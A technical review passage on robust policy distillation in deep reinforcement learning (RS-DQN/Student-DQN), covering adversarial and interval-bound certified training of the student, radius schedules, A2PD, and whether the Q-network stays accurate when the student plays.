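Student-DQN won't necessarily have this benefit. Its student never bootstraps, but it trains alongside the Q-network from the start and copies all of its erratic early choices, so it isn't a fresh network in the relevant sense. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a gradient-based attack.

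### Distilling during or after the teacher's training

Distillation is *offline* if the teacher finishes training before the student begins, and *online* if the student learns while the teacher is still improving. Most of Rusu and colleagues' experiments were offline, whereas Student-DQN is online. Its teacher and student are the same size, which is not unusual when compression isn't the goal. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses students the same size as their teacher, but trains them offline on a fixed dataset.

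*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, by Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues at Ericsson (2025), gives a good example of when offline distillation makes sense. The agent chooses one of 28 settings for how densely to pack data into each transmission to a phone. If it packs the data too densely, the transmission fails, and if it packs too loosely, it wastes capacity. It typically has to choose in less than ten microseconds, on hardware that often has room for a model of only a few tens of kilobytes.

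Their teacher was a DQN with about 105,000 parameters. They ran it through 1,000 simulated networks with randomly varied equipment, traffic and users, recorded about 20 million samples, and trained students on them with the KL loss. The smallest student had about 3,500 parameters, a thirtieth of the teacher's. In three test scenarios its throughput stayed within 0.6% of the teacher's and its reward within 2.2%. A network of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning had 10% to 25% lower throughput. The small network was evidently large enough to represent a good policy, but direct training did not produce one.

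A finished teacher also suits robustness work because its labels don't change from one update to the next. A researcher can train many students from one recording, as Khosravi and colleagues did with students of three sizes, and so could try a dozen defences without training another Q-network.

In online distillation, the teacher changes during training, and Rusu and colleagues were not sure it would work. They trained a DQN normally, saved a copy whenever it reached a new high score, and used the best copy so far as the teacher. The student's score was much steadier than the DQN's and ended up similar or equal to it. This method avoids most of the churn because the teacher changes only when it improves. Student-DQN instead copies the latest Q-network, even when its performance has dropped.

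*Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun and Fazli, 2019) presented a method closer to Student-DQN in the same year. Its teacher and student also train together on the same batches from one replay buffer, but only the teacher plays. Students with 3.7% of the teacher's parameters reached 91% to 99% of its score in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but only 16% in Beamrider. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, which lets the student ignore actions it is confident are not best, raised its Beamrider score to 59% of the teacher's.

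Their student's loss adds an ordinary Q-learning term to the KL term. That may help a tiny network, but it would be a poor choice for a robust one. The Q-learning term's target includes the student's own estimate of the next state's value, so a defence that inflated the student's values would also inflate its training targets. Separating the student from the Q-network is meant to avoid this problem.

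In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) make the case for letting the student play. They trained a Q-learning teacher in each of 1,000 random grid worlds and compared students that learned from different players' games. Students that learned from their own games matched the teacher's score in about a third as many steps as students that learned from the teacher's games. A good teacher rarely reaches bad states, so a student that only watches the teacher has few or no examples of how to recover when its own mistakes lead to one.

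These were small worlds with tables in place of neural networks, and the teachers were fixed. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that when a student learns from its own games in this way, its updates are not gradient descent on any single loss, because each change to the student also changes the states it learns from. In the tabular case, the student still converges to the teacher's policy, provided it gives every action some probability. With a reward term added, it can cycle forever. Student-DQN has no reward term in the student's loss, but its teacher keeps changing and its networks are not tables, so neither result settles whether the student converges. The replay buffer also weakens each update's effect on the states the student learns from, since much of the data comes from older versions of the student.

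A student can also play while a finished teacher labels the states it visits, as in these grid worlds, so this benefit doesn't require online training. Online training may be needed if attacks occur *during* training, because an ordinary DQN under attack from the start may never become a teacher worth copying. If a robust student does the playing, the Q-network can learn from games that the attacker has not ruined. This argument doesn't apply when training takes place in a simulator that nobody can tamper with, and distilling a finished teacher then looks simpler.

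### Settings and cost

Fischer and colleagues used the dueling architecture for both networks, which changes the student's loss. Writing V and A for the value and advantage streams, with subscripts for the two networks, it becomes

$$L = -\ln \sigma(A_S)_{a^*} + (V_S - V_Q)^2$$

Only the advantages determine the move, but the two streams share their early layers, and learning to distinguish good states from bad ones may help those layers extract the relevant features of the screen. A careless implementation would also let gradients flow back into the teacher here.

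They sometimes used a hybrid that applies the cross-entropy to the student's combined output instead of to A_S. For an ordinary frame, the two versions are identical because the combined output is A_S plus the same constant for every action, which doesn't change the softmax. The two versions can differ in certified training, where the network processes intervals and the bounds on the combined output may be looser.

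For exploration they used NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers and learns how much noise each weight should have. Only the student has noise, so the Q-network's targets and the student's labels stay free of it. During play they multiplied the variance of the noise by 4, which doubles its typical size, because the student lags behind the Q-network and may need more varied examples even after the Q-network has learned the right behaviour. The student's loss may also work against exploration, since noise makes the student miss its labels more often and training will tend to reduce that noise.

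The student and the Q-network have separate learning rates. A student with a high learning rate follows every flip in the labels, while one with a low rate averages over them but takes longer to learn real improvements. Rusu and colleagues found that their offline results held for learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001.

Training lasted 4 million frames, where a frame is one pass through the loop. At one update per frame, the student gets up to 4 million updates, close to the 5 million that Rusu and colleagues gave their students. But their students learned from 500 hours of expert play, or 27 million decisions, while the Student-DQN student learns from 4 million decisions by a player that starts untrained.

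The second network adds little overhead. Training stores one more set of weights and makes two updates per step instead of one, and Fischer and colleagues report that Student-DQN ran at a similar speed to DQN and needed a similar amount of play. The DQN that Rusu and colleagues used has 1.7 million parameters, which take about 7 megabytes at four bytes each, while a replay buffer of a million 84 × 84 frames takes about 7 gigabytes. After training, only the student has to run. The defences add more computation, because every step of a PGD attack on the training batch requires another forward and backward pass through the student.

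## Making the student robust to altered observations

This method applies every defence in step 5 of the training loop, where the student learns to copy the Q-network's choices, and leaves the Q-network's ordinary loss unchanged. A researcher can train the student on attacked frames, train it on proven bounds that cover every allowed frame, or penalise it for responding too sharply to small changes in the input.

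### Adversarial training

For adversarial training, Fischer and colleagues replace the clean frame in the student's loss with an attacked one, s_d:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\ln \sigma\big(S(s_d)\big)_{a^*}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

For each state s in the batch, the update has three steps:

1. The Q-network evaluates the clean state s, and its preferred action a* becomes the label.
2. PGD searches within the perturbation radius for an altered state s_d that moves the student off the action it prefers in s.
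3. The student evaluates s_d, and a gradient step raises the probability it gives to a* there.

Suppose the student gives "up" a probability of 0.57 on a clean Freeway frame, and the attack cuts this to 0.35. The loss rises from 0.56 to 1.05, so training pushes the student more strongly towards "up" on the frame where the attacker does the most harm. In the dueling version, the student's value estimate for s_d must also match the Q-network's value for s.

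The label comes from the clean state because the attack changes the observation but not the best action. The Q-network has no defence against attacks, and attacks computed on one network often work on another. If the Q-network labelled the altered observation s_d, it would often choose a bad action, and the student would learn to make the mistake the attacker wants.

The student, however, has to be given the altered frame, because copying a teacher's decisions on clean inputs doesn't make it robust, even if the teacher is. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack at a radius of 2/255, their robust teacher had 72.4% accuracy, while a student that matched its probabilities on clean images reached only 30.7%. At 8/255, the same comparison gave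 42.5% for the teacher and 0.5% for the student. Students that were given attacked images but matched the teacher's probabilities on the clean versions reached 73.6% and 41.6%, respectively.

The attacked state s_d depends on the student's weights, since PGD uses the student's gradient to find it, but Fischer and colleagues treat s_d as a constant when they compute the weight update. This loses almost nothing because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of s_d with respect to the weights is zero nearly everywhere. Also, by Danskin's theorem, if s_d is the worst allowed state, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient with s_d held fixed.

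Fischer and colleagues trained the student using PGD with ε = 0.004 and a single step. Their PGD takes k steps of size ε/k, so with k = 1 it is FGSM. A student trained this way might resist only one-step attacks, for instance by masking its gradients, though RS-DQN kept most of its score under a four-step attack.

PGD attacks the action that the *student* prefers, which looks like a mistake, or at least a missed opportunity, because that action may not be the label a*. If the student prefers "wait" and the teacher prefers "up", an attack on "wait" tends to raise the probability of "up", which makes the altered frame an easier training example than the clean one. Attacking a* would avoid this, and would make no difference when the two networks agree.

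### Certified training with intervals

PGD tries a few altered frames. Interval bounds cover all of them at once. Gowal and colleagues describe each layer's inputs by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can be applied to the two ends of each interval separately.

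Take a student with two inputs, two hidden units and two actions:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \text{up}=h_1+h_2,\quad \text{wait}=2h_2$$

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, "up" scores 0.5 and "wait" scores 0. The intervals for three perturbation radii are:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
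| h₂ | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Up | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.90 | 0.14 to 1.10 |
| Wait | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.48 |
| Lower bound on h₁ − h₂ | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| True smallest lead of "up" | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

At ε = 0.05, the lowest possible score for "up" (0.35) is above the highest possible score for "wait" (0.20), which certifies the action. At ε = 0.08, the two ranges overlap, so this test fails. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the last layer with the comparison. The lead of "up" over "wait" is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₂, or h₁ − h₂. Its lower bound is 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10, which is positive, so the action is certified at ε = 0.08 too.

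At a radius of 0.12, even the tighter test fails, although no attack within that radius works. The bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these never occur together, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, and h₂ is highest in the opposite case. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, describe a more precise alternative, the hybrid zonotope, which tracks how different units depend on the same inputs. It takes more computation and isn't needed for training. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on the loose interval bounds adapts until they become fairly tight. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds have produced the best networks, because they give a smoother loss to optimise.

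Training on the bounds uses the cross-entropy of the worst combination of scores, which is the lower bound for the label and the upper bounds for all other actions. At ε = 0.05, the label's lower bound is 0.35 and the other action's upper bound is 0.20, which gives a loss of 0.62. The clean loss is 0.47, and the true worst case is 0.53. Only the intervals can prove a limit on the worst-case loss, because the loss they give is never below 0.53, while the loss PGD finds is never above it. Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

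RS-DQN gets its interval bounds from DiffAI, a training system that Mirman and colleagues also use. Writing L_I for the interval loss, the student's loss is

$$L = \big(V_S(s)-V_Q(s)\big)^2 + \lambda_D\Big[\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(A_S(s),a^*\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L_I\big(A_S(\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(s)),a^*\big)\Big]$$

with λ_D = 1. L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean frame, and λ sets the balance between clean and certified training.

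Only the advantage stream A_S goes through the interval computation, since it alone determines the move. Bounding the combined output would make certification harder. If an attack could move V by 0.15 in either direction, the lower bound for the label would fall by 0.15 and the upper bounds for the other actions would rise by 0.15. The apparent lead would shrink by 0.30, although the change in V would not affect the real lead.

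### The annealing schedule

Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start the radius at zero and raise it slowly. Fischer and colleagues do this from frame 500,000 until training ends at frame 4 million, raising ε linearly from 0 to 1/255 while λ falls from 1 to 0. The Q-network starts learning at frame 80,000, so the student has 420,000 frames to learn about the game before the constraint begins.

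The DiffAI command that they published sets a milder schedule than the one they describe. Its weight on the interval loss stops at 0.5. It also uses a technique that Mirman and colleagues call InSamp, in which the box begins as a random point in the allowed region and grows to full size, while the share of the region from which its centre comes shrinks. The command widens the allowed region at the same time, so the box starts growing more slowly than in the described schedule. The two versions compare as follows, with box radii in grey levels:

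| Frame | Interval weight, described | Box radius, described | Interval weight, command | Box radius, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,375,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 2,250,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mirman and colleagues' definition of the command language could also mislead anyone reproducing this. Under that definition, the ramp would start after 3.5 million frames and last 500,000, rather than start after 500,000 and last 3.5 million. The definition probably has the two numbers swapped, since it would also turn Gowal and colleagues' gradual schedule into a long wait and a short jump.

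The command is the safer starting point. Gowal and colleagues also finished with half the weight on clean data for all four of their image datasets. InSamp can make a large difference in deep networks. When Mirman and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it reached 28.5% accuracy with InSamp but only 10.2% with ordinary boxes, which is about the accuracy of guessing. A DQN has far fewer layers and may not need InSamp.

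The schedule also affects which version of the student to keep. For adversarial training, Fischer and colleagues kept the version that scored highest in validation games. For certified training, they kept the final version, since an earlier one would have trained only on smaller boxes.

### Certified students with robust teachers

Two 2026 methods for image classifiers also distil a teacher into a certified student of the same architecture, but they start from a teacher that has already had adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist compares the networks' features, meaning the activations just before the last layer. The student's features on any allowed image x′ should stay close to the teacher's features on the clean image x:

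$$\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(x)} \|h_S(x')-h_T(x)\|_2^2$$

Computing this maximum exactly takes too much computation to be practical. An attacked image gives a lower bound, and intervals containing the student's features give an upper bound. For example, if a student feature lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the teacher's is 0.3, the feature contributes at most (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. De Palma trains on a blend of the two bounds.

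Melis and colleagues keep the teacher out of the interval computation, as RS-DQN does. Their loss for AD-CERT is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_I$$

where P_T and P_S are the two networks' output probabilities, and PGD computes x_adv against the student. The interval loss uses the true label. On CIFAR-10, the percentages of images that each network classified correctly were:

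| Radius | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The zeros are rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried to certify only ten images per teacher and gave up on each after 1,000 seconds. The benefit of having a teacher is also modest, since the best comparable method without one certified 64.4% at 2/255.

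De Palma found that the teacher's robustness was essential, and a Q-network trained on clean frames is not robust. This is less of a problem for RS-DQN than for image classification, where the true labels already provide the right answers and a teacher is useful only if it adds something else. In RS-DQN, the Q-network is the only source of labels. One could still apply this finding by adversarially training a student first, then using it as a second teacher for a certified student.

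AD-CERT also weakens the case for cross-entropy over KL. Matching a teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target for its lead. Melis and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the loss smoother, and their certified accuracy supports them. But their teacher is robust and has presumably learned sensible margins, which makes it a much better target than a Q-network's near-ties. The interval part of their loss also still pushes for a larger lead.

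Melis and colleagues also put very little weight on the intervals. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, they tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α improved accuracy on clean and attacked images and, up to a point, certified accuracy. They can use such low values because they certify afterwards with a much more powerful verifier, which divides a hard problem into cases. That verifier is too slow to give a proof for every frame while the game is running, so proofs during play require a student whose plain interval bounds are tight.

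### Widening the gap without an attack

In *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) trained a student offline without exposing it to attacks. For this method, called A2PD, they trained a teacher with Rainbow, an improved DQN, recorded 100,000 states with the teacher's outputs, and trained the student on 90% of them.

Let π(s, a) be the probability that the student gives to action a, and let the gap G(s) be the lead of the teacher's action a* over a rival:

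$$G(s)=\pi(s,a^*)-\pi(s,a)$$

The student withstands an attack δ if the gap stays positive for every rival. A Taylor expansion approximates each probability by a straight line around s:

$$\pi(s+\delta,a^*)=\pi(s,a^*)+\delta\cdot\nabla\pi(s,a^*)+\omega_1$$
$$\pi(s+\delta,a)=\pi(s,a)+\delta\cdot\nabla\pi(s,a)+\omega_2$$

The terms ω₁ and ω₂ contain everything that the straight lines miss. Qu and colleagues assume that they cancel, so that ω₁ − ω₂ = 0. Subtracting then gives

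$$G(s+\delta)\approx G(s)+\delta\cdot\nabla G(s)$$

If the attacker can change each input by up to ε, the worst δ lowers the gap by ε‖∇G(s)‖₁, where ‖∇G(s)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. A student is robust, to first order, if its gap is larger than that. Training should widen the gap on clean frames and shrink the gradient, and neither requires running an attack. For a gap of 0.5 and ε = 1/255, the absolute slopes must sum to less than 127.5, an average of about 0.0045 over 28,224 inputs.

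The assumption about ω₁ and ω₂ is strong. Suppose the gap depends on one input z as G = 0.5 − 40 · ReLU(z − 0.02), and the clean frame has z = 0. The slope there is zero, so the student looks safe, but an attacker who moves z to 0.05 lowers the gap to −0.7. A ReLU network has many such kinks, and the gradient at s contains no information about the ones nearby.

A2PD's loss has two parts. Write p for the probability of a*, and H for the entropy of the other actions' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. Entropy is highest when these actions are equally likely. The gap loss and the full loss are

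$$L_{\text{gap}}=-p^{\eta}H, \qquad L=L_{\text{gap}}+\beta\,\|\nabla_s L_{\text{gap}}\|$$

with η = 1/3 in the listed settings. Theorem 1 concerns the gap loss. If p is fixed, the loss is lowest when the rivals share the remaining probability equally, and this also minimises the strongest rival's share. With three actions and p = 0.4, for instance, rivals at 0.35 and 0.25 leave a gap of 0.05, while rivals at 0.30 each leave a gap of 0.10. In general the gap is then (np − 1)/(n − 1) for n actions, which is positive if p is above 1/n.

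With two actions, this loss has no effect. There is only one rival, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and its entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. The gap loss is therefore zero for every p, and so is its gradient, the gradient penalty. A student for Cart-pole, which can only push left or right, would learn nothing. Qu and colleagues' five Atari games all have at least three actions, so their experiments could not reveal this.

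A weaker form of the problem remains with three actions. If the student gives a* a probability of 0.01 and the other two actions 0.98 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.056. The gap loss then pushes up the score of a* about 250 times less strongly than cross-entropy would, even though this is when the student is most confidently wrong. Adding a cross-entropy term would solve both problems.

According to Theorem 2, minimising both parts is guaranteed to improve robustness. The proof uses another Taylor expansion and drops another error term, ω_pgm, because it is assumed to be small. It may be small when ε is very small, but Qu and colleagues give no bound on it, so the theorem does not certify any particular radius. The penalty also applies to the gradient of the gap loss rather than the gradient of the gap itself. When the rivals are equally likely, entropy is at its maximum and its gradient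 is zero, so the penalty does not discourage an attack that moves probability from one rival to another. This is harmless if p is above 0.5, since no rival can then overtake.

The best argument for A2PD is that it isn't specific to one kind of attack, and the trained students scored well under several. Qu and colleagues also argue that adversarial training is dangerous in the real world, since a self-driving car might have to experience accidents to learn from them. That objection doesn't apply to RS-DQN's defence, which alters stored frames inside the student's loss and never requires the agent to act on them.

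They also argue that A2PD is faster. It took 18.4 seconds per pass through the data, while adversarial training took 26.0 seconds with 4-step PGD, 41.1 with 10 steps and 68.1 with 20. Each extra step adds about 2.5 seconds, so training with the one-step attack in RS-DQN should take about 18.5 seconds, almost the same as A2PD.

A2PD requires tuning the penalty weight β instead of choosing an ε. In most of the games β = 0.01 worked best, although the listed setting is 0.1. With β = 100, the student matched the teacher's action in fewer than half of the held-out Road Runner states, and in Pong it lost every point even without an attack.

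### Choosing the radius

A natural starting point for limiting how much an observation can be altered is what an attacker could do. For 8-bit game frames, 1/255 is the smallest change that survives saving the image. Other inputs need their own limits. The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses 0.05 for one simulated walking robot and 0.15 for another, both on normalised observations, and 8/255 for a car-racing game played from images.

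A radius that is too large can make the task impossible, because two frames that require different actions may have overlapping perturbation regions. Certified training can fail at a smaller radius. In the two-input example, no attack works at ε = 0.12, but the worst-case scores are 0.14 for "up" and 0.48 for "wait", which gives a loss of 0.88. Halving the output weights lowers the loss to 0.78, and setting them to zero lowers it to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the student towards giving every action the same score in every state, which would make it impossible to attack but useless as a player. This problem doesn't arise at ε = 0.05, because the worst-case lead is positive and larger output weights reduce the loss. This is a good reason to start with a tiny box and keep some weight on the clean loss.

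Larger radii reduce clean accuracy more, even when training succeeds. Melis and colleagues' students lost 9 percentage points of clean accuracy relative to their teachers at a radius of 2/255, and 20 points at 8/255.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) studies attack strength in agents trained under attack. It compares the problem to crossing a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly distorted observation on open ground, but on the bridge the same distortion makes crossing impossible, so the agent never receives the reward it needs to learn from. But if the attacks are too weak, the agent learns nothing about resisting them.

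The method varies the attack radius from state to state. A second network estimates the return under attacks of different radii, and the attacker mostly stays within a radius that preserves a chosen fraction of the gap between the expected return without an attack and under the worst one. If these returns are 100 and 20, a fraction of 0.6 means that at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 must remain achievable.

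They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by fine-tuning a trained agent for 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed radius did well at that radius and much worse at others. Agents trained at random radii were robust over a wider range, and agents trained at adapted radii did better still, both with and without attacks. The experiment covered one task with three random seeds and did not use DQN.

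RS-DQN is less prone to the bridge problem because its labels come from clean frames, so the student still gets the right answer when the attack in its loss is strong. The finding about fixed radii is more relevant, since RS-DQN's adversarial training uses only ε = 0.004. Drawing a random radius for each frame would require no extra computation.

Training at a somewhat larger radius than the agent has to withstand may also help. Gowal and colleagues found that this made their classifiers generalise better, and Schott and colleagues got their best results by allowing occasional attacks of up to 0.5 when the nominal limit was 0.3. One can look for the largest workable radius by raising ε gradually until the student starts to disagree with its teacher on clean frames.

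## Whether the Q-function stays accurate when the student gathers the data

The case for two networks assumes that the Q-network learns the same values it would have learned without a robustness constraint. Fischer and colleagues state that the Q-network approaches Q* whatever the student learns, and cite convergence theorems for Q-learning. Those theorems apply to tables of values, but experiments with neural networks suggest that a Q-network's accuracy can depend a great deal on which policy plays the games it learns from.

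### The route that stays open

The student's loss doesn't change the Q-network's weights, the student's values don't enter the bootstrapped targets, and the two networks share no layers. A constraint on the student can therefore affect the Q-function only through the replay buffer, which the student fills because it plays all the games.

The replay route can leave gaps in the Q-network's data about the game but can't make that data false, since every stored reward and next state is what the game returned. If the constraint makes the student wait at a certain point in Freeway where the Q-network gives going up a higher value, the buffer will hold many examples of waiting there and few of going up.

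The exploration settings do little to fill such gaps. Fischer and colleagues used purely random moves as well as noise in the student's weights, but they lowered the rate of random moves from 1 to 0 over 200,000 frames. Their buffer holds only 200,000 transitions, or 5% of the training run, so the last random moves leave it before frame 500,000, when the certified constraint starts. From then on, the Q-network learns only from moves the student chose, with some noise.

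### What the convergence theorems cover

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- A table stores a separate value for each state and action.
- The player tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit meets this condition, and a constant rate doesn't.

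Watkins and Dayan's proof shows why it doesn't matter who plays. In the proof, each transition is written on a card with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The deck defines an artificial game, in which taking an action means drawing an old card for that state and action and replaying what happened. The current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this artificial game. As the deck grows, the artificial game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real game, so its optimal values do too. The cards don't record who chose the action or why. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) makes the same point, that the visits can follow any pattern as long as they never stop.

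The claim about RS-DQN would therefore be correct if the Q-function were stored in a table and the student kept trying every action in every state. Fischer and colleagues also cite *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2001), but it gives less support. One of its two algorithms starts with very high values and always takes the action with the highest current value, so its actions come from the Q-function rather than from a separate student.

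A neural network breaks the condition that each value has its own entry, and Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. For example, suppose state s₁ has one action, which earns nothing and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a ends the game with no reward, and action b ends it with a reward of −1. Suppose also that Q(s₁) = w and Q(s₂, a) = 2w, where w is a single shared weight, and that the Q-function already has the correct value of −1 for b. Setting w = 0 makes all the values correct.

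Training starts at w = 1, with γ = 0.99. The transition from s₁ has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and an estimate of 1, so it pushes w up in proportion to 0.98. Taking a in s₂ gives a target of 0 and an estimate of 2. The estimate there also changes twice as fast as w, so this transition pushes w down in proportion to 2 × 2 = 4. If the player takes a in a fraction q of the games, the average push is proportional to

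$$0.98 - 4q$$

w shrinks to zero when q is above about 0.25 and grows without limit when q is lower, even though all the data are correct. The Q-function rates action a higher throughout, so a player that copied it would keep w from diverging, but a student constrained to choose b would make w diverge. If the Q-function were stored in a table, any q above zero would be enough for it to converge.

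Theorists have studied this problem mostly for linear functions. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that if the player ignores the current Q-values, Q-learning may have no solution to converge to, or several. A player that mostly follows the current Q-values, with suitable randomness, keeps the weights bounded. This is encouraging for Student-DQN, whose player tries to follow them, but bounded weights don't guarantee the right answer. In one of their examples, the linear function can represent Q* exactly, yet ten runs from the same starting point ended in two different places. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, give a condition under which linear Q-learning converges with a fixed player, but show that the solution can still produce a suboptimal policy.

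Convergence theorems also exist for deep networks, but they rely on strong assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result for DQN in which the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. The result requires a network that can represent the true Q-function. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) proves convergence under further conditions on how the network, the updates and the data interact, and describes checking those conditions for deep networks as an open problem.

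In practice, values rarely grow without limit. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) cites experiments in which this seldom happened to DQN variants on Atari. But a network can still play terribly when its values stay finite.

### Networks that learn from another agent's games

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested what happens when a Q-network learns entirely from another agent's play. They trained pairs of double DQNs with the same architecture but different random starting weights. During training, only the *active* network played the game, but the *passive* network trained on exactly the same batches in the same order. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps on each of 57 Atari games, and both networks played test games after every round.

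The passive network usually did far worse than the active one, and in many games it never learned to play. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average. Their values were similar for the actions the active network usually took, but much less so for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

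Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause. Each network had computed targets from its own estimates, so they tested the effect of bootstrapping by giving the passive network the active network's targets. This eliminated the overestimation, but most of the gap in scores remained.

Their explanation is that the buffer contains few examples of actions the active network rates poorly, so the passive network has to estimate their values from other examples. Some estimates are too high, and the passive network picks those actions when it plays. In support of this, the passive network did better when the active one made more random moves, and worse when it trained more often on the same data.

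One experiment started with a trained network and an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. The copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the copy only had to predict the returns that the original earned, without bootstrapping. Its average prediction error fell as expected, but an agent that chose actions by its values played very badly. Evidently, a network can learn accurate values for the actions in the data and still have poor values for other actions.

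*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) had already reported this effect, and *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reproduced it with two different optimisers. In the 2022 experiments, the passive network's internal features also collapsed to a lower rank, meaning they varied in fewer independent ways. This collapse could be part of the cause or just another symptom.

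Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same effect in a different kind of agent, DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its environment responds and then practises inside those predictions. They compared active and passive agents on 31 tasks. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route ran through places that its training data had covered a median of 650 times. The passive agent, trained on the same batches in the same order, strayed into places covered a median of 37 times and never reached the goal.

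The Q-function can become inaccurate even when the student plays well. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) gives an example in which neural Q-learning diverges on a fixed dataset that includes every transition on the optimal paths but omits some other actions.

Letting the passive network play some of the games helps. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap was much smaller when 10% to 20% of the data in the network's batches came from its own games, and that it vanished at 50%. Chen and colleagues restored their agents' performance with new interactions amounting to about 6% of the original dataset. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had less success on 55 Atari games. Their two double DQNs shared one buffer, and the one that played 10% of the games still scored well below the one that played the other 90%.

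### When the player imitates the Q-network

Neither the Q-network in RS-DQN nor the passive network in the passive-learning experiments plays the games, but the Q-network's mistakes still affect them because the student learns from its labels. If the Q-network overvalues "up" in some state, "up" becomes the student's label, and the student starts going up there. The game then returns less than the Q-network predicted, and training on that transition lowers the value. This correction takes longer than in a standard DQN because the student has to learn the mistake first.

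Occasional disagreement between the two networks shouldn't matter much. A standard DQN also learns from random moves and from actions chosen by its older versions, which often differ from those it would choose now. The student just has to try the Q-network's highest-rated actions often enough.

A robustness constraint can prevent that in particular states. Suppose two frames are so similar that the constraint pushes the student to choose the same action in both, but the Q-network ranks a different action highest in each. The student may then almost never try the Q-network's top-ranked action in one of them. If the Q-network overvalues that action, the error can persist, and bootstrapping will pass it back to earlier states. The example with w, where the student kept taking b, is such a case. The problem is most likely to occur late in certified training, when the radius is largest and the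 clean frames have the least weight.

A high agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If the networks agree in 99% of states and the disagreements are independent, the chance of making 100 decisions without a disagreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a disagreement, the game may enter states that the Q-network's own play would not have reached. Many disagreements have no lasting effect, though, so this doesn't mean 63% of the data is useless.

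The Q-network in RS-DQN is probably much closer to a standard DQN than to a passive network, at least while the student copies it well. Nobody has measured this. Fischer and colleagues report only the student's scores, not the Q-network's accuracy or its score when it plays by itself.

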